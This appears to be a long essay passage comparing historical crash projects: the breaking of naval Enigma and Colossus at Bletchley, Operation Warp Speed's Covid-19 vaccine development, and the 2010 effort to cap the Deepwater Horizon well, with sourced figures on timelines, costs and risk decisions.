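Bletchley could spread a search over several bombes, but it had no four-rotor machines and too few three-rotor ones to compensate, according to Sale's *The Breaking of German Naval Enigma*. British engineers set out to design a four-rotor bombe and promised the Americans a solution by August or September 1942. When it became clear they would miss that date, the US Navy decided to build its own. The head of its codebreaking office approved the project on 4 September, a day after his deputy asked for the money. The British protested, and Turing, who inspected the American design that December, was unimpressed. The British machine entered service in June 1943 and the American one in August.

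On 30 October 1942, three British sailors swam to U-559, a sinking submarine near Port Said, and retrieved its codebooks. Anthony Fasson and Colin Grazier drowned when it went down, but Tommy Brown, who was 16, survived. One of the books was the current weather code, with which Bletchley could again get cribs (guesses at the text of encrypted messages).

After hundreds of bombe runs, the codebreakers discovered that the cribs worked so well because U-boats put the fourth rotor in a neutral position when they reported the weather. German weather stations ashore had only three-rotor machines. The existing bombes could handle these messages. Once the codebreakers had solved the other three rotors, they had only 26 positions of the fourth to try for the day's other messages. On 13 December Bletchley sent the Admiralty the positions of more than 12 U-boats.

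The Germans changed the weather book again on 10 March 1943. Bletchley expected to be unable to read the Shark cipher for months, but was reading it again in nine days with the help of a second book from U-559, one that U-boats used to report convoys. It broke the cipher on 90 of the 112 days to the end of June. From September, with the new bombes, breaking it usually took less than 24 hours.

Each success could also prompt the Germans to change their ciphers again. Admiral Karl Dönitz, who commanded the U-boats, suspected more than once that the Allies were reading his messages, but German cipher experts told him it was impossible. To protect the secret in the Mediterranean, by Hinsley's account, the British sent an aircraft or submarine to "discover" every supply ship before they attacked it. Strict need-to-know rules inside Bletchley served the same purpose. An Allied commander who used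 the intelligence carelessly could have lost it for everyone else.

### What the blackout cost

In June, July and August 1942, U-boats sank more than 100 ships a month, as Keegan (2007) reports in *The Battle of the Atlantic*. The loss of Shark was one of several causes. The Americans had entered the war without convoys along their east coast, where city lights made ships visible at night. U-boats began sinking these ships in January, before the new cipher came into use. German codebreakers were also reading the cipher that Allied convoys used. A US Navy study, *Effect on U-boat Performance of Intelligence Obtained from Decryption of Allied Communications*, found that this doubled the rate at which U-boats made contact and probably added more than 60 sinkings.

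Convoys also helped while Shark was still unreadable. Wilcox thinks they helped only slightly, but *The Battle of the Atlantic*, a British naval history (not Keegan's article of the same title), quotes the head of the Royal Navy as saying that summer that convoys off the American coast had "produced the anticipated decrease in losses".

The blackout probably did the most damage in the autumn, when the U-boats returned to the main convoy routes. Losses there rose sharply, then fell after December even though more U-boats were at sea. Erskine estimates that the recovery of Shark helped to save 500,000 to 750,000 tons of shipping in December and January alone. Winter storms also hamper submarines, so codebreaking may not explain the whole drop in losses. Still, this estimate is a better guide to the blackout's monthly damage than the summer's sinkings.

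### Colossus

The German high command used a different family of machines, which enciphered teleprinter messages. Bletchley called their traffic Fish. The main machine, made by the Lorenz company, had 12 wheels. By early 1942 the mathematician William Tutte had worked out its structure without seeing one, after a German operator sent nearly the same long message twice on the same settings.

To find the wheel settings for a message, the codebreakers had to compare the message with a long pattern generated by the wheels at every possible alignment and count how often the two agreed. Max Newman, who led this work, had a machine built for it in 1943. The machine read the message and the pattern from two loops of paper tape, which stretched and slipped out of step at high speed.

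Tommy Flowers, an engineer at the Post Office's research station in London, proposed to get rid of one tape by generating the wheel patterns electronically. His machine, Colossus, would need about 1,600 valves, the glass tubes used before transistors. People at Bletchley doubted that so many valves would run for long without one failing, and thought the war might end before he finished. Flowers had designed telephone equipment with thousands of valves before the war, and knew they were reliable if left switched on, since most failures came from heating and cooling.

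Bletchley carried on with the two-tape machines, but Flowers went ahead with the support of his own director. His team began in February 1943 and had Colossus running in December. Besides the valves, it used relays and stepping switches like those in telephone exchanges. By February 1944 it was working on real messages at Bletchley, and an improved model started on 1 June, five days before the Normandy landings.

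Much of the advance work for Colossus was in telephone engineering, and the people who most needed the machine were poor judges of whether it could be built. The four-rotor bombe looked like a smaller step because it extended a working design, but it ran about nine months late.

Colossus sped up and expanded codebreaking that was already working. Bletchley had been reading the Fish link between Berlin and the German commander in Italy since May 1943, according to Hinsley's (1992) earlier lecture with the same title, *The influence of ULTRA in the Second World War*. In March 1944 it broke the link to the commander in France, which helped the Allies locate all 58 German divisions in the west before the landings, with two important errors. The Fish deadline was also looser, because messages between senior commanders often discussed plans for weeks ahead and reading them five to seven days late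 did much less harm.

### Did codebreaking shorten the war by years?

Hinsley said in 1993 that Ultra had shortened the war by at least two years and probably four. At other times he was more cautious, and a British Academy memoir reports his view as certainly one year and perhaps two. He never thought Ultra won the war, because Britain and the Soviet Union had both survived the worst of it with little help from Ultra.

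Hinsley argued that without Ultra, the German general Erwin Rommel would have taken Egypt in 1942, and the Allies would have needed at least another year to clear North Africa. U-boats would have delayed the build-up of men and supplies for an invasion of France. An invasion in 1945 would then have met finished coastal defenses, new submarines and jet aircraft, so he thought the Allies would have had to wait until 1946. Erskine thinks the loss of Shark alone would have delayed the invasion until 1945, and says nobody can give a precise figure for the whole war.

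The first step has good support. The British commander in Egypt said at the time that, without Ultra, Rommel would have reached Cairo. For the Atlantic, the best evidence is from 1941, when sinkings fell from 282,000 to 120,000 tons a month after Bletchley broke the naval cipher. But Germany also moved 21 U-boats, a third of its operational fleet, to the Mediterranean during those months. Hinsley cites a calculation that Ultra saved about 1.5 million tons of shipping that year, but Erskine calls an estimate of that size over-simplistic.

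The case is weaker for 1943. The historians Allan Millett and Williamson Murray, whom Grimsley (2015) quotes, call the defeat of the U-boats the only episode in which intelligence alone had a decisive effect on operations. Hinsley contradicts this in his 1992 lecture, where he says that by March 1943 there were too many U-boats for convoys to avoid, and that Ultra was one factor in the victory alongside stronger escorts, better radar and aircraft that could at last cover the whole ocean. In 1993 he attributed the fall in sinkings that spring to the return of Ultra, a simpler and less convincing explanation.

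Keegan thinks the Allies could have won in the Atlantic without codebreakers. He cites a count in which U-boats sank only 272 of the 43,526 ships that sailed in transatlantic convoys. This is weak evidence, since some of those ships arrived because the Allies had used Ultra to steer them around the submarines. John Ferris, who wrote the official history of Britain's signals intelligence agency, says in the BBC's *Bletchley Park's contribution to WW2 'over-rated'* that "Intelligence never wins a war on its own." He accepts that Bletchley hastened victory, but not necessarily by as much as earlier estimates claimed.

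The atomic bomb also counts against the longer estimates. The Americans had one ready by August 1945, and a Germany still fighting then would have been a likely target. When a listener raised this in 1993, Hinsley called it speculation but agreed that the chances of the Allies using it on Germany were "quite high". For the war to last four more years, Germany would have had to hold out until 1949 against an enemy with a growing stock of atomic bombs. A saving of some months, perhaps a year, is much easier to defend.

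## Covid-19 vaccines and Operation Warp Speed

Two Covid-19 vaccines received emergency authorization in the US in December 2020, 11 months after Chinese researchers published the virus's genetic sequence. Nobody had previously developed a vaccine against a new pathogen in under four years, according to BioCentury. On 30 April 2020, the *New York Times* had warned in an editorial that a vaccine "probably won't arrive any time soon", a line Gross and Sampat quote in their comparison of the pandemic with wartime research.

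Designing the vaccines took very little of the 11 months. Companies spent most of the time testing whether the vaccines worked, and more money could shorten some parts of the testing much more than others.

### From the sequence to the first shots

The virus's genetic sequence came out on 10 January 2020, and the German company BioNTech, Pfizer's partner, began work on its vaccine the same day. The American company Moderna injected its first volunteer on 16 March in a phase 1 trial, which tests safety and dose, usually on fewer than 100 people. Phase 2, with up to a few hundred volunteers, followed in May. Phase 3, which tests whether a vaccine prevents disease and involves thousands of people, began on 27 July. Pfizer started enrolling volunteers for its own large trial the same day.

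Moderna had its first phase 3 results on 15 November. *Shooting at a Moving Target* notes that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorized the Pfizer vaccine on 11 December and Moderna's on 18 December. So Moderna took about nine weeks to go from the viral sequence to a first injection, 19 more to reach phase 3, another 16 to get results and five more to receive authorization.

Operation Warp Speed began on 15 May, two months after Moderna's first injection. It joined the US health and defense departments with private companies and aimed to produce 300 million doses, the first by January 2021. Peter Navarro, a White House adviser, had asked for a "Manhattan Project" for vaccines on 9 February. Moncef Slaoui, a drug industry veteran, became the program's scientific head. 1619 Education reports that he asked whether the job was "empowered 100%" before he accepted, and that he stood beside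 the president at the launch four days later.

Auditors working for Congress later asked the program's six vaccine companies how their work differed from normal. GAO's *Operation Warp Speed* (2021) supplies most of this comparison:

| Step | Usual practice | Covid-19 vaccines |
|---|---|---|
| Whole process | Four years or more | 11 months |
| Animal safety studies | Before the first human trial | Often during human trials, or borrowed from similar vaccines |
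| Review of phase 2 data before phase 3, at one company | 6 months | 3 weeks |
| Large-scale manufacturing | Mostly after the trials | During the trials |
| Safety follow-up before the FDA's decision | At least 6 months after the last dose | A median of 2 months |
| Delivery of some factory supplies | Within a week | 4 to 12 weeks |

Supplies arrived more slowly than usual because every vaccine maker in the world wanted the same things at once.

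### What existed before January 2020

The Pfizer and Moderna vaccines use mRNA, a molecule that carries instructions for making a protein. In these vaccines, the protein is the spike, which the coronavirus uses to get into cells. The body makes copies of the spike, and the immune system learns to recognize it. Bare mRNA falls apart quickly, so researchers had learned to wrap it in tiny particles of fat. It also provokes an immune reaction of its own, which they had dealt with by altering one of its chemical building blocks, a change they had described by 2008. Once they had a method that worked, they could make a new vaccine mostly by changing the mRNA sequence, without having to grow the virus.

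They also had to know which shape of the spike to copy, because the spike changes shape as it enters a cell and the most useful antibodies recognize the earlier shape. In 2013 researchers working on respiratory syncytial virus, a common cause of lung infections, learned to lock that virus's equivalent protein in its earlier shape. By 2017 others had done the same for coronavirus spikes, including that of MERS, by replacing two neighboring amino acids with proline, a stiffer one. In January 2020 scientists lined up the new sequence with the old ones, found the matching place and made the same replacement. Five of the six Warp Speed candidates used this replacement.

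The trials relied on older institutions too. Moderna's phase 3 trial ran at about 100 sites. According to NIH (2020), 25 of those belonged to a network that the government's infectious disease institute had built from its existing research groups. One of the lead investigators ran a unit for testing HIV vaccines.

Most of the money went through the Biomedical Advanced Research and Development Authority (BARDA), a small agency that Congress created in 2006 to prepare for epidemics and biological attacks. BARDA could pay companies large sums in advance and promise to buy what they made. It had authority to spend less than $3 billion in total from 2014 to 2018, but by April 2021 its Covid contracts came to $26.5 billion. The National Institutes of Health, the main US funder of medical research, had spent about $4 billion on Covid by then. It normally sends proposals through slow rounds of expert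 review, so to save time it gave many researchers one-year additions to grants they already held.

After this much advance work, the companies had a good candidate and a standard way to test it. No regulator had ever licensed an mRNA vaccine, and this one could still have failed in people, but the companies did not need a new idea of the kind that van Merwijk thought alignment still lacked in 2022.

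### Overlapping the stages and building at risk

Vaccine companies usually finish one stage of development before starting the next. Two of them told GAO that they do this partly to limit their losses, since each stage costs more than the one before and the results may show that continuing is pointless. Much of the usual delay therefore protects the company's money and does little for patients. If someone else covers the loss, the company can start phase 3 while phase 1 is still running and stockpile the vaccine before knowing whether it works.

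Warp Speed covered the loss by paying directly for trials and factories, which economists call push funding, and by agreeing to buy large numbers of doses at set prices, which they call pull funding. The deals ranged from $1.2 billion for AstraZeneca to $2.48 billion for Moderna, according to government figures in ANCOR's *What you need to know about Covid-19 vaccine trials* (2022). Pfizer's $1.95 billion deal was only for doses. By the end of 2020, the two departments had committed about $13 billion to developing, making and distributing vaccines.

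Gross and Sampat (2021), in *The Economics of Crisis Innovation Policy*, defend this kind of spending on the grounds that paying for too much research in a crisis usually costs far less than paying for too little, so redundancy that would be wasteful in normal times makes sense as insurance. Rough figures for Covid support this. One estimate they cite elsewhere puts the pandemic's health and economic cost to the US through 2021 at $16 trillion, or about $24 billion a day if spread evenly from March 2020. The losses were not spread evenly, and no vaccine ends a pandemic overnight, but even if the estimate were ten times too high, the $13 billion would equal less than a week of average losses.

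Some shortcuts involved more than money. At least half the companies began human trials without finishing certain animal studies. One of them relied instead on more than ten earlier animal studies of its platform (the general method behind a family of vaccines). Another company did not take the time to find the smallest dose that worked. It chose a dose that people tolerated and that seemed most likely to succeed, knowing that it might use more vaccine per person than necessary while doses were scarce.

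How much Operation Warp Speed accelerated vaccine development is unclear. Pfizer and BioNTech paid for their own phase 3 trial and finished a week ahead of Moderna, which had much more government help. But Pfizer had a guaranteed buyer, and the government helped several companies get equipment and supplies. The program probably did more to increase the number of doses than to make the first one available sooner.

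### Waiting for people to fall ill

In phase 3, half the volunteers got the vaccine and half got a placebo, an injection with no vaccine in it. Neither the volunteers nor the staff assessing them knew who had received which. The volunteers then went home, and the researchers waited for enough of them to catch Covid. Efficacy is the share of illness that the vaccine prevents. If the vaccinated group falls ill at one-twentieth the rate of the placebo group, efficacy is 95%.

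| | Pfizer/BioNTech | Moderna |
|---|---|---|
| Volunteers | 43,548 | 30,420 |
| Gap between the two doses | 21 days | 28 days |
| Cases counted from | 7 days after dose 2 | 14 days after dose 2 |
| Cases in the vaccine group | 8 | 11 |
| Cases in the placebo group | 162 | 185 |
| Efficacy (95% interval) | 95.0% (90.3 to 97.6) | 94.1% (89.3 to 96.8) |

The FDA had asked for an efficacy of at least 50%. Moderna's monitors knew well before the final count that the vaccine had met this standard. When they first reviewed the data, 90 of the 95 cases were in the placebo group. If the vaccine had done nothing, each case would have been about equally likely to come from either group, and the chance of a split that favorable would have been less than one in a billion billion.

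Spending more on a bigger trial could shorten the wait. People in Moderna's placebo group fell ill at a rate of 56.5 per 1,000 per year, so a group of about 15,000 would have about 16 cases a week. With a tenth as many volunteers, Moderna would have needed about a year to see 90 placebo cases. The company could also get its answer sooner where the virus was spreading faster, so the trial would accumulate cases fastest during the worst months of the epidemic.

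Other delays did not depend on the size of the trial. Moderna could not count a case until 42 days after a volunteer's first injection, because the doses were 28 days apart and immunity took another 14 days to develop. Nobody could avoid this wait without deliberately infecting volunteers. Monitoring for side effects also took time. The FDA accepted a median of two months of follow-up because most harmful reactions to vaccines appear within six weeks. *Safety and Efficacy of the BNT162b2 mRNA Covid-19 Vaccine through 6 Months* (2021) acknowledges that no data beyond two months were available when the Pfizer vaccine was first authorized. Nobody therefore knew how long its protection would last.

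In *Road to COVID-19 vaccine is fast, safe*, Simunaci reports that Slaoui likened the work to motor racing, where a driver has to know what speed is still safe. Even a trial of this size cannot rule out rare side effects. Pfizer's trial had a better than 83% chance of detecting a reaction that affects one person in 10,000, but little chance of detecting much rarer ones. After the launch, severe allergic reactions were found at a rate of about 11 per million doses. At that rate, fewer than one case would be expected from the roughly 40,000 vaccine doses given in the trial, which had also excluded people with a history of such reactions. Doctors could treat these reactions, and most began within 15 minutes of the injection. Two earlier emergency vaccination programs were less lucky with what they failed to check.

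### The arithmetic of parallel approaches

Slaoui and Matthew Hepburn, who directed the program's vaccine work, set out its plan in *Developing Safe and Effective Covid Vaccines* (2020). They wanted eight candidates, two on each of four platforms, so that the program could still succeed if one company or method failed. Government scientists first looked at more than 70 candidates, and the program eventually announced six, on three platforms.

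Suppose, purely for illustration, that each of six candidates has a 30% chance of working and that their fates are independent. Each then has a 70% chance of failing. The chance that all six fail is 0.7 multiplied by itself six times, or about 12%, so the chance that at least one works is

1 − 0.7⁶ ≈ 88%.

Now add a 20% chance of some flaw that all six share and that would ruin every one of them. At least one works only if that flaw is absent and the six do not all fail for separate reasons:

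0.8 × (1 − 0.7⁶) ≈ 71%.

Part of the drop occurs because the shared flaw lowers each candidate's own chance of success to 0.8 × 30%, or 24%. If each candidate's overall chance stays at 30% with the flaw included, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 75%. In either case, adding candidates cannot raise that chance above 80%. When each has a 24% chance, going from six candidates to 12 raises it only from 71% to 79%.

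All six Warp Speed candidates taught the immune system to attack the spike protein. Using different platforms helped protect the program if a factory could not produce or a delivery method did not work in people, but not if the spike was the wrong target or antibodies against it made the disease worse. Pfizer's researchers planned for that last possibility with a rule for stopping the trial if severe cases accumulated among the vaccinated. The spike turned out to be a good target, so the program never faced a failure that would have affected all six candidates.

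The platforms' track records did not predict which vaccines would be ready first. By the end of January 2021, the two mRNA vaccines were already in use, even though no product on that platform had been licensed. Novavax and Sanofi used purified proteins, the most proven of the three platforms and the one behind hepatitis B and tetanus vaccines. Novavax was in phase 3 but had not finished scaling up its manufacturing, and Sanofi, working with GSK, was the only one of the six companies that had not reached phase 3. An official who had backed only the protein platform would have had no vaccine to distribute that winter. Johnson & Johnson's vaccine, which uses a harmless virus to carry the gene for the spike protein, won authorization early in 2021. AstraZeneca's works in a similar way, but in June it was still in late-stage trials in the US, as was Novavax's.

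A company could also fail with a promising platform. The German firm CureVac, which was outside Warp Speed, used mRNA for the same stabilized spike in similar fat particles, but its vaccine had an efficacy of 48.2%, according to *Viral vector and nucleic acid vaccines against COVID-19*. Even if the US had correctly chosen mRNA, it could have picked the wrong company if it had backed only one. The deals with AstraZeneca, Novavax and Sanofi were worth about $5 billion together, which is a fair measure of what it cost to insure against a wrong choice.

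### The missing doses

Slaoui had predicted "a few hundred million doses" by the end of 2020. BioCentury judged that too optimistic by a factor of about ten. By 31 January 2021 the companies had released 63.7 million doses, enough to give two doses to about a tenth of the US population. The country had recorded about 449,000 Covid deaths by 5 February. This window had no fixed closing date, but a vaccine that arrived in the eleventh month could not help people who had already died.

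Building at risk had given the companies a head start, but they were still short of factories, supplies and trained people. Most of the world's vaccine manufacturing capacity was already in use before the pandemic, and too few plants could put finished vaccine into sterile vials. Army engineers oversaw the expansion of factories. Officials used emergency powers to give 18 supply contracts priority and sped up visas for foreign technicians. They also asked for 16 military staff to work in quality control at two plants until the companies could hire their own.

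It was production that fell behind, even though Ord's distinction between insight and grind, from the history of the atomic bomb, would suggest that money could speed up production more easily than science. Slaoui's forecast was also a poor guide for planning, even though he knew the industry well and had billions of dollars to spend.

### Cost, access and neglected treatments

Critics called the program wasteful because the government was paying for hundreds of millions of doses that might be thrown away. A strong reply is that the program cost far less than the pandemic, and some economists thought the US was spending too little. By March 2021 it had spent nearly $3 trillion on the pandemic and recovery, with less than 1% going to research on vaccines and treatments. The program's relatively low cost doesn't settle who should profit from it, though. Government scientists helped invent the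 Moderna vaccine, and the pandemic revived an old argument about whether companies should own patents that come out of public funding. Outsiders also had trouble judging the deals because Warp Speed was, in Gross and Sampat's words, "notoriously opaque".

The purchase agreements put Americans near the front of the line, which critics called vaccine nationalism. Other governments, and the international fund that bought vaccines for poorer countries, had far less to spend. The trials that US money paid for probably did help people elsewhere, since anyone could read the results. A defender could add that US-funded factories eventually helped them too, but this is a less convincing defense of how doses were distributed in early 2021, when vials, chemicals and filling plants were all scarce and a dose for one country often meant one fewer for another.

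The focus on vaccines also left nobody in charge of treatments. During the Second World War, a US government office had looked for duplication and gaps in medical research. Nobody had that job during the pandemic, and researchers around the world ran many trials of a single drug, hydroxychloroquine. No such office handled questions about masks, school closures and lockdowns either. The National Institutes of Health did set up a program to coordinate trials. Gross and Sampat, writing in mid-2021, also warned against drawing firm conclusions while so many records were still closed.

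Their criticism also shows a limit of parallel approaches. Six vaccine companies could all recruit from a practically unlimited population of healthy adults. But treatment trials need willing patients who currently have the disease, and a patient who enters one trial usually cannot join the others. Past a certain point, adding another trial of the same drug makes it less likely that any of them will enroll enough patients to show whether the drug works.

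## Capping the Deepwater Horizon oil well

In 2010, several teams at the oil company BP worked in parallel on ways to stop a blown-out well in the Gulf of Mexico. Unlike the vaccine companies, which could each run their own trial, the teams had only one well to try their ideas on, and some of those ideas could have made the leak much worse.

The Macondo well blew out on 20 April and set fire to the Deepwater Horizon, the rig drilling it. Eleven workers died, and the rig sank two days later. Oil then poured into the sea from a broken pipe almost a mile down until 15 July. *Stopping the Spill*, a draft written that November by staff of the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling, says the industry had only two proven ways to deal with such a leak in deep water. BP could close the blowout preventer, a 53-foot stack of valves and cutting rams on the seabed,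 or drill a relief well, which would meet the first well far underground so that engineers could plug it with cement. BP expected the relief well to take about 100 days.

For anything else, BP had to adapt shallow-water equipment or invent its own. Money was no obstacle, and one contractor recalled that if a team could not get ahead of other customers at a machine shop, BP "bought the machine shop".

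| Method | Dates in 2010 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Closing the blowout preventer | 21 April to 5 May | Failed |
| Containment dome | 6 to 7 May | Failed |
| Tube pushed into the broken pipe | 16 to 25 May | Collected about 22,000 barrels in all |
| Top kill | 26 to 28 May | Failed |
| "Top hat", a loose-fitting cap | From 3 June | Collected up to 15,000 barrels a day |
| Burning oil drawn from a side line | From 16 June | Burned up to 10,000 barrels a day |
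| Capping stack | Closed 15 July | Stopped the flow |
| Static kill | 3 to 5 August | Filled the well with mud and cement |
| Relief well | 2 May to 19 September | Sealed the well permanently |

### The blowout preventer and the dome

Engineers using remotely operated vehicles spent two weeks trying to close the blowout preventer. It took them nearly ten days to find out that one of their control panels operated the wrong ram, one meant only for tests. Transocean, which owned the rig, had changed the plumbing without properly recording it. Meanwhile, oil and sand were wearing down the parts that BP needed to close.

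BP already had steel domes used on shallow leaks after Hurricanes Katrina and Rita, so it had one ready for deep water by 4 May. It planned to lower this 98-ton dome over the larger leak and pipe the oil up to a ship. Under pressure, methane and cold seawater combine into hydrate, a solid like ice. BP meant to prevent this by circulating warm water once the dome was in place, but the hydrate formed while crews were still maneuvering the dome. The hydrate blocked the opening and made the dome float up toward the ships above, until engineers regained control.

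BP had told the Interior Department that the dome's chance of success was "Medium/High". Its chief operating officer for exploration and production, Doug Suttles, later said that BP's engineers had put the chance at 50% at best. Experts elsewhere in the industry had expected hydrate to make the dome fail. The physicist Richard Garwin, who joined the government's advisers a few days later, thought simple modeling would have predicted the result. His *Science (and Technology) to Tame a Wild Deep-sea Oil Well* (2010) gives his account of the effort. BP learned from the failure. When it installed the top hat in June, it injected methanol to keep hydrate from forming, and the cap worked.

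### How much oil was flowing?

From 28 April to 27 May, the government's official estimate of the flow was 5,000 barrels a day. Government scientists later concluded that the well had released about 62,000 barrels a day at first and 53,000 by mid-July, as the reservoir lost pressure.

BP had evidence that the early estimate of 5,000 barrels a day was too low. When it pleaded guilty to criminal charges, the company admitted that a senior executive had withheld from Congress data that contradicted this estimate. It also admitted that its engineering teams were producing much higher estimates at the time, according to the Justice Department's *BP Exploration and Production Inc. Pleads Guilty*, which reports both admissions. BP paid $525 million to settle charges that it had misled investors, and SEC (2012) cites internal data showing that the flow could be as high as 146,000 barrels a day. That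 figure was an upper bound, so it doesn't show that BP knew the true rate.

Garwin pointed out that BP had a strong reason not to measure the flow. The law set a fine of up to $1,100 per barrel spilled, or $4,300 for gross negligence. At the lower rate, the fine would be about $0.5 billion for a leak of 5,000 barrels a day over 86 days, and $5.4 billion for the government's final estimate of 4.9 million barrels. BP maintained that the size of the leak would not affect its response.

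The total remained in dispute for years. The Interior Department's *Scientific Teams Complete Peer-Reviewed Assessment of Oil Flow Rate Methodologies* gives the 4.9 million figure an uncertainty of about 10%, and WHOI (2011), the Woods Hole Oceanographic Institution, separately estimated about 5 million. BP suggested in 2010 that the government's total was 20% to 50% too high. *A method for the production of large volumes of WAF and CEWAF* gives 3.19 million barrels as the figure later accepted for oil that entered the sea. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Louisiana (2016) counted another 0.81 million that BP collected before it reached the sea, for a total of 4 million. Even this lower total averages more than 46,000 barrels a day, nine times the official estimate of early May.

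### The top kill

In a top kill, engineers pump heavy drilling mud into the top of a well fast enough to force the oil back down. Paul Tooms, BP's vice president of engineering, told the commission's staff that the top kill was unlikely to work at the planned pumping rates if more than 15,000 barrels of oil a day were coming up. On the day the operation began, a BP engineer told a senior official that the limit was 13,000. The official replied that a new government estimate would soon put the minimum flow between 12,000 and 25,000. BP went ahead. Its chief executive, Tony Hayward, had publicly put the chance of success at 60% to 70%, while a contractor who took part thought it was "tiny".

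BP pumped mud into the well at up to 53 barrels a minute on the first day and 80 on the third, but this did not stop the oil. It also pumped in scraps of rubber and golf balls, which failed to clog the leak. BP had told the government's advisers the day before the operation that it would not use them.

BP's engineers met overnight to work out why. They suspected the rupture disks, weak points built into one of the well's outer pipes to relieve pressure. If the disks had collapsed during the blowout, the mud could have escaped sideways into the rock. Oil could then escape the same way if BP closed the top of the well, and might break through the seabed where nobody could contain it. BP had been considering a second blowout preventer next, but the company and the government now ruled out closing the well and concentrated on collecting the oil.

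Several government scientists later thought that the oil had been flowing too fast and had thrown the mud back out. If so, the low flow estimate both encouraged a doomed attempt and led BP to draw the wrong conclusion from its failure. But the cause is still uncertain. Scientific American's *How Science Stopped BP's Gulf of Mexico Oil Spill* describes mud spewing from the well on the live video. Garwin also watched the video, but saw only the usual oil and gas while BP was pumping fastest. He thought most of the 30,000 barrels of mud had gone down into the rock.

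Tyagi, Smith and Bourgoyne (2011), in *Analysis of Well Containment and Control Attempts*, calculated that the top kill might have worked at pumping rates above 109 barrels a minute, but with more risk to the well. They also thought a sealed cap should have been considered earlier. Bud's Offshore Energy's *Macondo still matters to be resolved* (2021) asks whether stopping the top kill prolonged the spill by 48 days. It may have, but nobody knew in May whether the well could withstand harder pumping, and both BP and government participants recalled agreeing to stop.

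Collecting the oil went better, though BP kept underestimating how much equipment it needed. Hayward hoped the top hat and the burner ship would together contain "the vast majority of the oil", but their combined capacity was 25,000 barrels a day, less than half the flow. BP blamed a shortage of suitable ships. A senior Coast Guard official said BP had not considered ships on charter to other companies until the government pushed it to.

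### How the government learned to oversee BP

BP needed government approval for its main operations, but the officials who approved them could not judge whether a plan would work. The Minerals Management Service, which regulated offshore drilling, had at most five people in Houston, where BP was running the effort. One of them worked more than 80 hours a week and still missed over half the engineering meetings he was supposed to attend. When senior officials asked two of the agency's employees what they would do if the government took over, both said they would hire a major oil company.

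On 12 May Steven Chu, the energy secretary and a Nobel Prize-winning physicist, brought a small team of scientists to Houston. Engineers from three national laboratories were already there. Most of them had to learn petroleum engineering first, and they had no formal place in the chain of command. The laboratory engineers worked on the 18th floor of BP's building and the regulators on the third. One regulator went more than two months without dealing with the engineers. BP answered requests for data but volunteered little, so the scientists had to know what to ask for.

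The scientists gained more influence over BP's plans after the top kill failed. While BP's engineers were discussing the failure behind closed doors, the regulator Lars Herbst and Admiral Kevin Cook of the Coast Guard walked in and said they had a right to be there. From then on, the scientists questioned BP's plans and made it prepare for worst cases. On 19 June, 60 days into the emergency, a letter required BP to submit every pending decision on containment for review. In July, Admiral Thad Allen, who led the national response, began approving the major steps himself.

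Some of the scientists' contributions were valuable. Garwin suggested drawing oil through the blowout preventer's side lines, and the government pushed BP to fit the new cap with pressure gauges accurate to 2 pounds per square inch, when the old gauge could be off by 400. Other efforts wasted time. BP put a gauge on the top hat at the advisers' request, which tied up a remotely operated vehicle, and teams from three laboratories tried to interpret readings from an instrument that was probably frozen in place.

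Tooms complained that theoretical scientists had slowed the work and that they think about risk differently from engineers. The government's scientists were unimpressed by BP's expertise in managing risk because its well had just blown out. In *Applications of science and engineering to quantify and control the Deepwater Horizon*, McNutt, Chu and colleagues (2012) credit cooperation among government, universities and industry with solving several unexpected problems, though they had helped lead the effort themselves.

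By mid-June BP was planning to install a capping stack, a smaller blowout preventer that could seal the well. The government held up installation for a few days to study the risks. On 13 July, about two hours before BP was due to close the valves, Exxon and Shell raised new concerns, and Allen ordered another 24 hours of analysis. A leak in the capping stack caused another day's delay.

Each day of delay released at most about 53,000 barrels of oil. Paul Hsieh, one of the government's modelers, later estimated that an underground blowout could have released up to four times as much oil as the well already had, or roughly 20 million more barrels. On those figures, a day of checking was worthwhile if it reduced the chance of a blowout by about a quarter of a percentage point. The 48 days after the top kill are harder to justify, because at least 1.8 million barrels entered the sea in that time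 on the government's flow figures, and waiting would have had to reduce the chance of a blowout by about nine percentage points. BP's theory about the rupture disks accounts for more of that time than the government's reviews do, and it is unclear how soon BP could have had a sealing cap ready.

### The reading of 6,600 psi

Before the capping stack closed, a Well Integrity Team of government scientists and laboratory engineers worked out how to tell whether the well was leaking underground. The team calculated that about 100,000 barrels would have to escape before oil reached the seabed, and that the path would close again if BP reopened the well quickly. To be safe, the government set a leak limit of 20,000 barrels.

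The main test was the pressure at the top of the closed well. This is roughly the pressure in the reservoir minus the weight of the oil column above it. The reservoir had started at almost 12,000 psi, and by Garwin's figures the column took off about 3,000, so a sound well tapping a full reservoir would have read about 9,000. Months of flow had lowered the reservoir's pressure, but nobody knew by how much. Hickman, Hsieh and colleagues (2012), in *Scientific basis for safely shutting in the Macondo well*, give the rules that BP and the government agreed in advance:

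- Below 6,000 psi, the well was probably leaking badly, and BP had to reopen it within six hours.
- Above 7,500 psi, it was probably sound and could stay closed for at least 48 hours.
- Between the two, either the well had a slower leak or the reservoir had lost more pressure than expected. BP could keep it closed for 24 hours while scientists tried to find out which.

BP closed the well on the afternoon of 15 July. The pressure rose to about 6,600 psi and then barely moved.

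BP thought the reservoir was depleted and the well was sound. A member of the government's team reported that his model implied a leak of about 3,500 barrels a day. Garwin, who had opposed even running the test, wanted the well reopened at once. After an hour and a half, the science advisers agreed that the well was leaking and that BP should reopen it.

Admiral Cook reminded the senior officials that they had foreseen a reading like this and had agreed to allow 24 hours for it. His argument prevailed, and the well stayed closed overnight. By the team's numbers, the risk was modest, since a leak of 3,500 barrels a day would take nearly six days to reach the 20,000-barrel limit. But some advisers doubted that their instruments would detect a leak at all.

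Hsieh was a groundwater specialist in California who had never worked on oil before that summer. BP had warned against sharing the pressure data because of the risk of insider trading, so a colleague in Houston sent Hsieh a phone photo of the pressure curve. Eos' *The Deepwater Horizon Disaster and Modeling Under Pressure* (2020) describes how Hsieh laid the photo over a graph from his own model and adjusted the model until the two matched.

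He used MODFLOW, a groundwater simulation program, and assumed a square reservoir, a flow of 55,000 barrels a day for 86 days, and no leak. That flow totals 4.7 million barrels, about 4% of the 110 million in the reservoir. But oil and rock expand so little as pressure drops that losing even 4% of the oil can lower the pressure a great deal, unless the surrounding water expands to fill the space. BP had estimated that there was four times as much water as oil. When Hsieh assumed there was none, his model gave a reading of 6,600 psi for a well with no leak.

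He ran the model three times, in different units and with different code, and presented it by conference call in the morning. BP presented its own case at the same meeting. Participants disagreed afterward about which was more persuasive, but the government decided to keep the well closed and review the decision every six hours. BP had offered much the same explanation the evening before, but it faced a fine for every barrel spilled, so it was useful to have an independent model that reached the same conclusion.

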